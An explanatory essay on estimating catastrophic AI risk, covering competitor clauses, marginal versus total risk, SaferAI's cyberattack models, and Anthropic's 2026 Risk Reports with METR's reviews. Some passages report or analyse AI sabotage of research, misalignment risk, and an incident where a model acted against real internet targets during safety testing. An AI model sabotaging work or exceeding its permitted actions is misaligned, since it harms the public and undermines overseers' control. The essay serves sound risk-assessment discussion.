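A race to the bottom happens suddenly, when one developer's weak safeguards lead others to weaken theirs. Suppose three companies' safeguards block 99%, 95% and 90% of dangerous requests, and a fourth company releases an equally capable model that blocks only 20%. The first three might all drop to 30%. Each would still block more than the newcomer, but 70% of dangerous requests would now get past their safeguards, up from at most 10%.

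In a gradual erosion, several companies each relax their safety measures slightly, in ways that seem reasonable on their own, and the combined effect becomes large before anyone notices. Williams and colleagues consider both gradual erosion and sudden collapse plausible without government intervention. A sudden collapse would be easier to see and more likely to provoke a public backlash. To detect a gradual erosion, someone would have to track total risk across the industry.

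The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for a gradual rise in total risk that can happen even if nobody relaxes a safeguard. Several models each add a small amount of risk without crossing a threshold for new dangers, and the increases accumulate, as in the six releases. The Forum also warns that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. These warnings come from a group representing companies that have themselves adopted competitor clauses or similar provisions. The Forum describes how risk creep could occur but doesn't estimate how much has already occurred.

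This growth would be difficult to detect from companies' existing reports. The increases in the six-release example could be added up only because every developer used the same kind of baseline and counted the same events. If one company measured its increase against the tools of 2021 and another against a rival's latest model, their sum would be meaningless. Ziosi and colleagues note that more mature industries usually judge safety against a stable baseline, and warn that without one, risk across the AI industry could rise undetected.

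A company's standard of acceptable risk can also drift with its competitors' choices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft's framework 10% on how well it shows that its thresholds keep risk within tolerable limits. One of the paper's objections was that Microsoft's comparison with current open-weight models made the assessment "contingent on other companies' risk tolerance".

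The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as current ones, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would address the race to the bottom if companies kept the commitment. It would not stop risk creep from more capable models, because a safeguard that blocks 95% of dangerous requests lets through more serious help as the model improves.

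### The case for considering rivals

Companies that consider their rivals' conduct argue that one developer's safeguards may achieve little if others don't adopt them. Google DeepMind wrote in its September 2025 framework that the social value of some measures falls significantly unless the whole field applies them. OpenAI justifies its clause on similar grounds. The careful company still has to spend resources on its safeguards. Constantin reported that as OpenAI's Astra model neared a critical hacking threshold, the company introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

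Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to pausing development. It wrote in its February 2026 policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted by andreisavine in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*). On this view, a careful company that falls behind also loses its chance to influence what happens at the frontier.

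Williams and colleagues find it intuitively reasonable to scale back a safeguard that no longer makes the world much safer. They also point out that strict safeguards can attract customers, business partners and staff, and prepare a company for future regulation, so they may hurt its competitiveness less than they appear to. The case for scaling back safeguards because of what rivals do is strongest for misuse, when attackers can easily switch to another model. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a company's safeguards reduce the danger from its own systems whatever its rivals do.

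Other industries rarely accept this kind of reasoning. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. They found a closer parallel in biosecurity, where people sometimes argue that one more laboratory working on a virus adds little risk if several already do. But those laboratories operate under far stricter public oversight than AI developers.

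OpenAI's conditions answer part of the criticism. The stated purpose of requiring the company to remain more protective than its rival is to prevent a race to the bottom, and the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic's former clause had a similar requirement. Two companies bound by this condition could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since neither could go below the other's current level. Both could still weaken their safeguards towards the level of a third company with very weak ones, as in the example of the newcomer.

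OpenAI has promised to publicly acknowledge any adjustment, which addresses the concern that erosion would go unnoticed. Outsiders could count the adjustments and examine the information OpenAI shared to justify them. But they would still need to know how much risk each adjustment added, and the promise does not cover increases caused by more capable models with unchanged safeguards.

### Whether any developer has used a competitor clause

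As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a developer invoking a competitor clause. Companies have reasons to avoid doing so. Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer that recognised a danger, installed safeguards and later weakened them would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Announcing the change, as OpenAI has promised to do, would also give critics and claimants a dated record of it.

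Some developers have instead changed or reinterpreted their policies. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that, under the new policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, the company would no longer stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. If Anthropic had invoked the old clause rather than adopting a new policy, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own.

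xAI, the developer of the Grok models, departed from its own limit without citing a rival at all. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after setting the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

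Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered an outside review which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. This fits the pattern of gradual erosion, although a company can weaken its written commitments without weakening its actual safeguards.

OpenAI has publicly moved in the other direction at least once. In August 2026, after early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter security for the company's research systems and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. The following month, OpenAI wrote that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and that it had done so before.

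OpenAI could also take rivals into account without using its clause, through the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary reviews. It would then have no specific duty to announce an adjustment. In the framework, OpenAI separately promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, but it may summarise or redact these disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property.

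## Whether one developer can estimate the total probability of catastrophe

Someone has to estimate total risk to notice it gradually rising. Developers know their own models best, but much of what determines total risk lies outside any one company.

### What a total estimate requires

An estimate of the total risk from misuse needs at least five inputs, and a developer can observe only part of each.

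| Input | What the developer can observe | What only rivals or governments know | What nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own models and safeguards | Test results, blocked requests, misuse it detects | Thefts or misuse that the company missed | Which safeguards future attackers will defeat |
| Rivals' models | Public releases and published test results | Unreleased models, confidential safeguards, training plans | What the next generation will be able to do |
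| Malicious actors | Attempts on its own service | Police and intelligence files | How many people will try, and how skilled they will be |
| Society's defences | Public information about vaccines, software updates and emergency plans | Classified defences and known weak points | How well defences would hold against a new kind of attack |
| Reactions to the release | Rivals' announcements and customers' behaviour | Rivals' private decisions to speed up or relax safeguards | What would have happened without the release |

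Chen and colleagues' *MARIA* framework gives four reasons why evaluators may have no correct answer to check their results against: it can be unknowable, delayed, expensive or withheld. Rivals withhold details of their safeguards, but an agreement to share information could fill that gap. Large trials with volunteers are expensive, but a developer with enough funding can run them. The number of attackers over the next five years is delayed, since it will become clearer only when it is too late to use in the estimate. What would have happened if the developer had held its model back is unknowable, because nobody will ever observe it.

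Attackers are especially hard to count. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that cybercriminals reveal little about their operations, and what they do reveal is usually their successes. Victims may keep an attack secret to protect their reputations, and they can't report attacks they never noticed.

A developer can't make up for its uncertainty about attackers and society's defences by testing its own model more thoroughly. Suppose it estimates risk by multiplying how much the model helps attackers, how many attackers there are, and how often society's defences fail. It could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 about the first, 4 about the second and 3 about the third, in either direction. If these errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 6.1. Knowing exactly how much the model helps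 attackers would reduce that only to about 5.9.

A developer's internal evidence is more useful for estimating the risk that AI systems act against their developers than the risk of misuse, because the developer can study its models' behaviour and test its controls on them without knowing how many terrorists there are. But total risk also includes the risk from every rival's systems, and a developer can do little to find out whether another company's unreleased model is sabotaging that company's research.

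A developer can still state a number by assigning probabilities to everything it doesn't know and reporting a wide range. Whether the range is useful depends on the limit it has to meet. A range of 0.1% to 4% a year would be enough to reject a model under a limit of 0.01%, but would not show whether the model met a limit of 1%. Companies have rarely set such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on how well they define the risk they will accept, and every company scored below 25%.

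### When a difference is easier to estimate than a level

One response is to estimate only marginal risk, the difference a model makes. Williams and colleagues write that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, while a comparison can be meaningful even if both probabilities are uncertain. Chen and colleagues argue that computing the difference in risk between two systems is more practical than computing the risk of either. Both arguments assume that if the estimate with the model is too high, the baseline estimate is too high by a similar amount.

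Let A be the estimated risk with the model and B the estimated risk in the baseline. The variance of an estimate, the square of its standard deviation, measures how uncertain it is. The covariance measures how far the errors in two estimates move together. The variance of the difference is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Suppose an analyst estimates a 10% risk over a decade with the model and 9% without it, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The covariance of the errors is then 16 times their correlation. The correlation doesn't change the estimated difference of 1 point, but it greatly affects the uncertainty of that difference.

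| Correlation between the errors | Variance of the difference | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.6 points |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 points |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 points |
| 0 | 32 | 5.7 points |

If the estimates of risk with and without the model have a correlation of 0.99, the analyst can be fairly confident that the model adds some risk. At 0.5, the difference between them is exactly as uncertain as either estimate, and the analyst can hardly tell whether the model raises or lowers the risk. At lower correlations, the difference is more uncertain than either estimate.

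Even a correlation of 0.99 would be too low for a very small difference. If the model added 0.2 percentage points and the levels were as uncertain as before, their errors would need a correlation of about 0.9997 for the increase to be twice its standard deviation.

Errors in the two estimates are strongly correlated when both rest on the same threat model, which is the analyst's account of who might attack and how. If the analyst overestimates the danger from government weapons programmes that would never use the AI model, the mistake adds the same amount to both estimates and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

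A mistake about the number of attackers affects estimates of both absolute and marginal risk. Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of success in the baseline and a 5% chance with the model, but the analyst can't tell whether to expect one attempt every 10 years or one every 100. The yearly risk with the model is 0.5% in the first case and 0.05% in the second. The marginal risk also differs by a factor of ten, at 0.1 or 0.01 percentage points. Only the relative increase, 25%, is the same in both cases. An analyst who knows how much a model helps but not how many people will use it can therefore give a reliable estimate of the relative increase, but not of the absolute or marginal risk.

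Errors in A and B are less correlated when a developer uses a rival's model as the baseline. If attackers choose whichever model helps them most, and the new one is the best, the risk after its release (A) depends mainly on the new model, while the risk before its release (B) depends on the rival's. The developer has tested its own model internally but can study the rival's only from the outside, so a mistake about the rival's hidden safeguards changes B and barely affects A. Reactions to the release also weaken the correlation, because they occur only if the model is released.

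A developer that declines to estimate total risk because it knows too little about its rivals should be just as cautious about claiming that it adds little to the risk from their models. The errors in its risk estimates for its new model and the baseline would correlate more strongly if the baseline were its own previous model.

Subtracting a baseline helps least with new kinds of catastrophe. Murray and colleagues note that if nobody has ever carried out a certain attack, the baseline has no attackers and no attempts, and the analyst has to choose absolute values for both. The baseline risk is then zero, so the marginal risk equals the total risk and is just as hard to estimate. The same applies to a takeover by AI systems if the baseline is a world without AI.

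*MARIA* compares human reviewers with an AI system. This is easier than estimating the effect of a frontier model, because an organisation can give both the same applications and the method assumes that the human process is tolerably safe. A developer can't observe the same year with and without its model, and nobody has shown that the existing risk from AI is tolerable.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

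Cybercrime is easier to quantify than most catastrophic risks because attacks happen all the time. Murray, of the research organisation SaferAI, and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they estimated the number of groups carrying it out, the attacks per group each year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage in dollars a year, which is a level of risk for that kind of attack but not a probability of catastrophe.

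Their baseline is a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. Most of the data came from the preceding two or three years, before criminals had widely adopted AI. One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's files and demand payment. The baseline calculation is:

10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

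The 6.4% chance of success is the product of the probabilities of several steps, all of which the attacker has to complete. For example, the team estimated a 65% chance of spreading through the company's network and an 80% chance of encrypting its files.

Murray and colleagues could roughly check these inputs against payment data. If other criminals earn similar amounts, the inputs imply total ransoms of about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. Nobody can make a similar check on an estimate for an event that has never happened.

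The team then asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how each input would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI model that could solve particular hacking tasks, and nine agreed. For each input and level of AI capability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They discussed the results in a workshop and then revised their answers.

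A single scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert, so the human panel covered only the scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The researchers then combined the estimates in a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for every input to produce a range of possible damage.

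In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised expected damage, but the ranges around the estimates were wide. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts estimated the number of attacking groups at 3.7 at the 5th percentile and 57.8 at the 95th, with about 12 the most likely. If every other input stayed at its baseline value, yearly damage would range from $38 million to $592 million across those estimates. The baseline was 10 groups, so it is unclear from these estimates whether AI increases the number of attackers.

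Human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities for the individual steps, with an average gap of less than 6%. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare the two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage, the humans' estimates could be more than ten times as high. Some human answers were questionable, including one expert's value that was a third of the baseline, which the expert had apparently ignored.

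AI appeared to reduce the damage in two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts thought current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower, more symmetric ranges than the lopsided ones in the baseline, which lowered the average further. Part of the apparent reduction therefore came from estimating the baseline damage and the damage with AI in different ways, and subtracting one from the other could not remove that error.

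Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and consider the risk models more useful for comparisons, such as which attacks to defend against first. The nine results also do not add up to total cyber risk, because each covers a narrow scenario and the team left out defenders' reactions, entirely new kinds of attack and the safeguards on AI models. They also note that rare disasters may account for much of the expected damage, although experts find them hard to estimate. An estimate of catastrophic risk would consist almost entirely of such disasters.

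The lack of past cases makes expert judgement hard to avoid. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early models of unprecedented AI risks must rely heavily on it. The paper notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert estimates for power plants, though nuclear experts can start from past failure rates.

### A 10% chance of extinction and low-risk models

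Individuals sometimes give a figure for total risk without any model of this kind. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", the British radio station Gaydio reported, but was worried about a superintelligence that might arise when AI builds smarter versions of itself.

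These statements are compatible because they cover different systems and periods. The 10% is a personal estimate of the danger over ten years from any company's models, including those that don't exist yet. Anthropic's published conclusions mainly concern its own current models. A yearly risk that started at 0.01% and doubled every year would reach 5.12% in the tenth year and total about 10% over the decade. Someone who expected this could consider today's models low-risk and still be alarmed about the decade as a whole.

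The risk from present models is hard to separate from the risk from future ones. If today's models help researchers build dangerous models sooner, they contribute to a later catastrophe even though they could not cause one themselves. A developer that reports low risk from its present models needs to say whether that finding includes this contribution.

News reports also differed on whether the 10% was conditional. Axios reported it as the unconditional chance of extinction. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, described it as the chance "without proper safeguards". If Maxwell's description were right, the overall chance would be lower, since developers might adopt proper safeguards in time.

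The software engineer Jake Gold objects to publishing such numbers at all. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), he argues that the public will treat a figure from Anthropic's head of alignment science as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. The range of opinion among people who work on the problem supports this criticism. In a survey at one AI safety summit, estimates of the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 ran from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%.

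Gold's objection applies equally to a confident claim that the risk is negligible, since that is also a prediction without a track record. Murray and colleagues defend uncertain numbers by arguing that they let experts find exactly where they disagree. This is a good argument for publishing a calculation with its inputs, but a much weaker one for publishing a single figure, because two people who both estimate 10% may disagree about every step that leads to it.

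### Estimates that need less information

A developer can avoid guessing what its rivals will do by publishing conditional estimates. It might put total risk at 0.3% a year if rivals match its safeguards, 0.8% if they keep their current ones and 2.0% if they abandon them. Readers can then supply their own probabilities for the three cases. Someone who considers them 20%, 50% and 30% likely would get a total of 1.06%. A more optimistic reader who chose 50%, 40% and 10% would get 0.67%.

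Conditional estimates separate what the developer knows about its technology from its opinion of its competitors. But a developer could leave out the worst case, or treat rivals' behaviour as independent of its own when its release might cause them to drop their safeguards. The estimates still depend on the number of attackers and the strength of society's defences, unless the developer states assumptions about those too.

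One conditional estimate of this kind is the risk if all developers acted like the one making the estimate. Anthropic considers this risk in its Risk Reports. The developer needs no secret information about its rivals because it assumes they are like itself, but the estimate may be far from the actual total if they are more careless.

A developer needs less outside information to estimate own-systems risk than total risk. It can leave out catastrophes that involve only other companies' models, and it doesn't have to work out what attackers would have done without its models. Most of the evidence about sabotage by its own AI systems is inside the company, but its estimate of misuse risk will be less reliable because it still depends on information about attackers and defences.

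Unlike marginal risks, own-systems risks can also be used to set an upper limit on the total. If every developer reported its own-systems risk for the same events and period, the total risk from their systems would be at least the largest figure and at most the sum of all the figures. For example, if five developers reported 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%, the total would be between 0.7% and 2.0%. Marginal risks can add up to zero even when the total is 5%, as in the earlier example of five equivalent models.

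The upper limit fails if a developer outside the group causes a catastrophe with its own model, and it depends on honest and accurate figures. But it would let an outsider estimate total risk from AI without asking any company to assess its rivals.

### A public body that combines confidential estimates

A public body with access to confidential information could estimate the total risk. Williams and colleagues consider a gradual build-up of risk especially plausible without "a regulator or other body monitoring the total level of risk", though they don't describe how such a body would work. It could collect each developer's test results, descriptions of safeguards and estimates of the risk from its own systems, combine them with what governments know about attackers, and publish a range for the total without revealing any company's secrets.

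The main advantage of a body that could compare developers' training methods and safeguards is that it might see how their risks overlap. In the example with five developers, the total probability would be close to 0.7% if the same hidden flaw caused nearly all the failures, and close to 2.0% if the companies almost never failed together. No developer could tell from its own records which figure was closer to the truth.

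An organization that added up developers' estimates would first have to require them all to use the same definition of catastrophe and the same time period. It would also need to check the estimates, since a developer that expected a high total to lead to stricter rules would have a reason to report a low figure. Publishing the total could reveal individual estimates if few developers took part. With only two, either could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

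Companies have already done some of the necessary work voluntarily. Williams and colleagues mention joint evaluations, such as one between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and in September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered discussions among AI companies about auditing each other. Mutual audits would help them compare safeguards but wouldn't give them intelligence about attackers. Companies can also refuse voluntary access. Gaydio cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its newest model before its launch. A body that relied on companies' consent might therefore lack information about the newest models, for which past tests are least informative.

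A body with legal powers to demand information could learn most of what rival developers and governments keep from one another. It would still have to guess how capable the next models will be and how many people will try to misuse them. Its estimate of total risk over the coming year could be considerably better than any single developer's, but its advantage over a decade would be much smaller, because most of the models that matter do not exist yet.

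## Anthropic's risk reports, which state both quantities

A developer that knows little about its rivals can still estimate what the risk would be if they all acted as it does. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic considers both this hypothetical risk and the marginal risk from its own systems. It published the first report in February 2026 and the second on August 14, under rules it introduced when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

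### From a promise to a recommendation

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to keep the risk from its own systems acceptable regardless of what other developers did. The October 2024 version had expressed that promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which one company can't secure a safe outcome by holding back alone because the overall risk depends on many developers. It concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, has not yet arisen.

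For each of four threats, the policy now states separately what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends to every frontier developer. For known chemical and biological weapons, and for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations but doesn't guarantee it. For novel weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models. Its recommendation is more demanding and would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. For automated research, Anthropic expects to lead the industry but writes that it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI advanced enough to do such research.

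The old promise therefore survives as an expectation for known weapons and misalignment. For novel weapons and automated research, it has largely gone.

### What a Risk Report must cover

Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse own-systems risk, which it calls "remaining absolute risk" and explains as the risk left after its own safeguards. It must also discuss whether its models have crossed the policy's capability thresholds and, where relevant, whether its safeguards meet the industry-wide recommendations. Finally, it gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

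Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it believes that a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems. In the earlier example of five equivalent models, each developer had a marginal risk of zero, although attackers had a 5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer that made this promise would have to acknowledge the 5% risk as well as report the zero.

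More duties apply when two conditions hold. Anthropic must have determined that the risk "imposed industry-wide by AI systems such as ours" is high, and it must be justifying a decision to go ahead partly by arguing from marginal risk. The report then has to cover four further subjects:

- how Anthropic's current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected the risk assessment;
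- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier;
- what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve a Risk Report and then share it with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. But if marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

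These rules leave Anthropic considerable discretion. Anthropic decides whether industry-wide risk is high, and if it finds the risk "moderate", it can argue from marginal risk without the four-part analysis. The approval rule applies regardless of that finding, but it depends on whether marginal risk played a major or minor role in the decision, and the policy doesn't define those terms. A company that had relied on marginal risk in a close decision would have a reason to call that role minor.

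### Two definitions in the report and another in the policy

In the introduction to its February report, Anthropic defines the two quantities it considers for each threat. "Marginal" risk is the risk its systems add to the risks from other developers' systems, so the baseline is a world that already has every rival's AI. "Absolute" risk is the risk that would exist across the industry "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours".

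That absolute level is the risk there would be if all developers did the same as Anthropic. It differs from total risk because real rivals have different models and safeguards. It also differs from the leftover risk that the policy calls absolute, because it covers a whole hypothetical industry rather than Anthropic alone.

An invented example shows how far apart these levels can be. Suppose five developers could each, independently, lose control of a model and cause a catastrophe. The developer that writes the report has a 0.1% chance of doing so each year. Its four rivals are either careless, with a 0.5% chance each, or careful, with a 0.02% chance each.

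| Quantity for one year | Careless rivals | Careful rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Own-systems risk | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Risk if all developers did the same | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Total risk | 2.08% | 0.18% |
| Marginal risk | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |

Only total risk changes noticeably with what rivals do. With careless rivals, total risk is about four times the risk if all developers did the same, and with careful ones it is little more than a third of that risk. A reader who had exact numbers for both of the quantities Anthropic defines still could not tell whether the rivals were careless or careful.

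The 0.50% also depends on assumptions that the February definition leaves open. With ten developers instead of five, it would be about 1.0%. Companies with the same models and practices would probably share hidden flaws, so their failures would not be independent. If all five always failed together, the risk would be 0.10%.

For misuse, the hypothetical level is a better test than own-systems risk of whether a developer's safeguards would be good enough as an industry standard. Own-systems risk may be low simply because attackers prefer a rival's unprotected model. Suppose that one attacker tries each year, with a 5% chance of choosing the careful developer's model, and that the model's safeguards leave an attacker who chooses it a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The careful developer's own-systems risk is then 0.02% a year. If every developer had the same safeguards, the attacker would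 have no easier option, and the risk would be 0.4% a year, twenty times as high.

Sabotage by AI systems complicates the definitions further. Anthropic's February report treats sabotage as something that makes a later catastrophe more likely, rather than as a catastrophe in itself, and focuses on cases where it would raise that likelihood by about half or more. If the chance of a later catastrophe were 10%, sabotage that raised it by half would bring it to 15%. A 1% chance of such sabotage would therefore add 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. A rating of "very low" could describe either the 1% or the 0.05 points.

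In August, Anthropic defined misalignment risk more formally, as expected harm. Mowshowitz sets out the definition, which breaks the risk from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic adds up its results for known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The sum is the level of risk from its own systems, measured in harm instead of probability, with nothing subtracted for rivals. It covers only present models, including the ways they could cause future models to be misaligned. Despite the equation, Anthropic states its conclusion as a word instead of a number. Mowshowitz accepts the equation as accounting but does not know how anyone would measure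 the terms.

### The verdicts of February and August 2026

The August ratings were the same as February's or worse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security practitioner's review of the 186-page report, found that none of the four threats had risen above "low".

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (called sabotage in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
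| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, later revised to low | No higher than low |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The practitioner treats the rating for automated research as unchanged, but Anthropic's February table had "very low".

Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the misalignment rating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the main incident, Claude Mythos 5 took actions against real targets on the internet while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it without its normal safeguards in late July. Anthropic guarantees complete coverage in the report only up to July 15, before those tests took place.

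Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's view that its formal argument probably still supports an overall risk rating of "very low", partly because the same argument rates one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". This objection seems right, because expected harms add up and the total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one component. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", but notes that nobody has strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium".

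The rating for known weapons changed because Anthropic discovered that it had been wrong about its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who gave feedback on its models used them without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Roughly 50,000 people took part, in about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but it still raised February's "very low" rating to "low", although the danger had not grown since then. The mistake would have affected the hypothetical level as well as own-systems risk, because an accurate estimate of what would happen if everyone copied Anthropic's practices requires Anthropic to know what those practices are.

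There is no sign that Anthropic has ever rated its marginal risk differently from the risk if all developers did the same. Its February summary gives one rating per threat, as do the published accounts of the August report, although Mowshowitz welcomes that report's coverage of both quantities. One rating can describe both quantities when both are low, but not when the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic's own contribution is small, which is the case that matters most for the policy. The published ratings suggest that this case has not yet arisen, so the four-part analysis and the special approval have probably never applied.

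The February report briefly argued that the benefits to society of continuing to develop and deploy Anthropic's models outweighed the risks. Its reasons were that Anthropic rated all four risks as low and that continuing would keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial work.

### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers have focused mostly on automated research. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. It found the claim inadequately supported, even though METR had access to some non-public material. METR published two versions of the review, one covering the report as METR first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's revisions, and recommends the first version.

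*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's October work, the first outside look at the August report, as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. In the full external review that Anthropic's policy describes, reviewers could instead publish any criticism that did not reveal confidential information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of any Risk Report, but Mowshowitz noted in a commentary on the August report that the Trust had not done so.

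METR had much more access for its next review, published on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had as of July 15 was low. But it says those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold for accelerated research, which Anthropic's August report had not concluded.

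METR also judged that the August report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

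The public statement was compatible with the private estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. Most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to allow for 1.3 or 1.5 as easily as 1.97. Any verdict that gives only which side of a line an estimate falls on, including "low", has this problem.

METR could agree that the risk was low and still find it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold, because the threshold is an early warning. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says it is most concerned about effective computing power, a combined measure of hardware and efficiency, growing between a thousandfold and ten billionfold in a year. The policy's example of doubled progress, which would reach the threshold, is an 81-fold gain. The low end of the dangerous range is about twelve times that.

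On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Readers have to take much of this on trust because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it.

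### Anthropic's statement that it has met the threshold

At the beginning of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. A few days later, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

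On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

Doubling the rate of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity, so the definition of the threshold matters a great deal. Cotra reasons that progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter about equally, the required increase in labour is the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Because discoveries become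 harder as the easy ones run out, Cotra puts today's figure at perhaps ten times, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The February wording could also be read as setting the threshold at doubled productivity, in which case Anthropic would, on these estimates, have passed it well before November.

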